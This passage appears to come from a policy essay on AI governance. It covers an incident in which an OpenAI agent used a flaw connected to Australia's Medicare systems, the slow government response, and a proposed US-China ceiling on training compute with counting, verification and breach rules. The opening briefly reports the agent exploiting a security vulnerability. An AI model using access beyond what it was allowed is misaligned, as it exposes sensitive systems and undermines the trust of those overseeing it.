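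OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". However, the flaw stayed open for 88 days after the agent used it, and a criminal could have found it too.

Australia caused some of the delay itself. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nothing for nine days. OpenAI had described the problem as a "security vulnerability", so staff treated it as an ordinary software flaw. A common form with a field for whether an AI agent was involved might have got the report to the right people sooner, but they would still have needed a plan. According to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, AI incidents did not clearly fit any of the hazards in the government's crisis framework, which sets out who takes charge.

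On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The government also plans a dedicated regulator with significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A national law could require OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the next incident, but it would not help Fiji if the same agent broke into a hospital there. Countries with little influence over AI companies therefore have the greatest need for a shared channel.

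### A ceiling on training runs

A limit on training compute requires more forums than an incident warning does, and the order in which they are used matters. Suppose the United States and China agree in principle that no developer may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

They would negotiate the terms in their own dialogue, where no other state could hold up the talks. Once they had a text, they would invite the countries their companies might move to. If the other permanent members agreed, the Security Council could then extend the ceiling to everyone.

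The two governments would also need a rule for counting training operations. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then start a second run of the same size from the finished weights. Each run would be below the ceiling, but the model would have used 1.8 × 10^26 operations in total. The rule should therefore count all the computation that went into a model, including earlier runs. American and Chinese technical experts could write a provisional version within months, and ISO and IEC could turn it into a standard later.

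Verification would begin with chip registers and joint inspections, and a new agency would take over once one existed. Centralization makes the most sense for this function. Inspectors will be among the first to see that better algorithms have made the ceiling too high, so the agency that employs them should also propose changes to the ceiling. Ho and colleagues similarly put standards and monitoring in one organization.

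Suppose inspectors discover a model that used 1.8 × 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could have trained it in roughly three to seven weeks, depending on the precision of the calculations and how efficiently the chips ran. The run would probably be over before diplomats had finished discussing it, so the response would have to deal with the finished model. The developer's government could forbid anyone to use or release it, and inspectors could check that the company's data centres were not running it, but they could not rule out a hidden copy. The agreement might therefore let the other side do one training run of the same size, which would remove much of the advantage of cheating but leave the world with two models above the ceiling.

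| Step | Both inside | United States outside | China outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | US-China dialogue, then other states | UN General Assembly, which can adopt a text over American objections | United States and its allies, perhaps starting in the G7 |
| Counting rule | Experts from both, then ISO and IEC | ISO and IEC, with American experts if they wish | ISO and IEC, with Chinese experts if they wish |
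| Verification | Joint inspections, then an agency | Inspections in member states only | Inspections among allies; satellites and chip records for China |
| Response to a breach | Ban on using the model, perhaps a matching run | Members can punish each other but have little hold on American companies | Members can punish each other; China already faces chip controls |

Without the United States, the ceiling would not cover most of the world's AI computing power, and a vote in the General Assembly would not give China a reason to obey it. The negotiators could still agree on the counting rule, which American regulators might find useful for their own laws.

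Without China, a ceiling is more plausible but might not last. The United States and its allies could inspect each other's data centres but would have to watch Chinese ones from outside. American companies are only months ahead of Chinese ones, so Washington would probably insist on lifting the ceiling as soon as it believed a Chinese developer was about to exceed it. Good intelligence about China would therefore matter more than inspections of American data centres.

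If the United States and China both stayed outside the treaty, a ceiling would restrain almost nobody. The other states could still write the counting rule, and since an ISO standard takes years to develop, it would be worth starting before either country decided to join.
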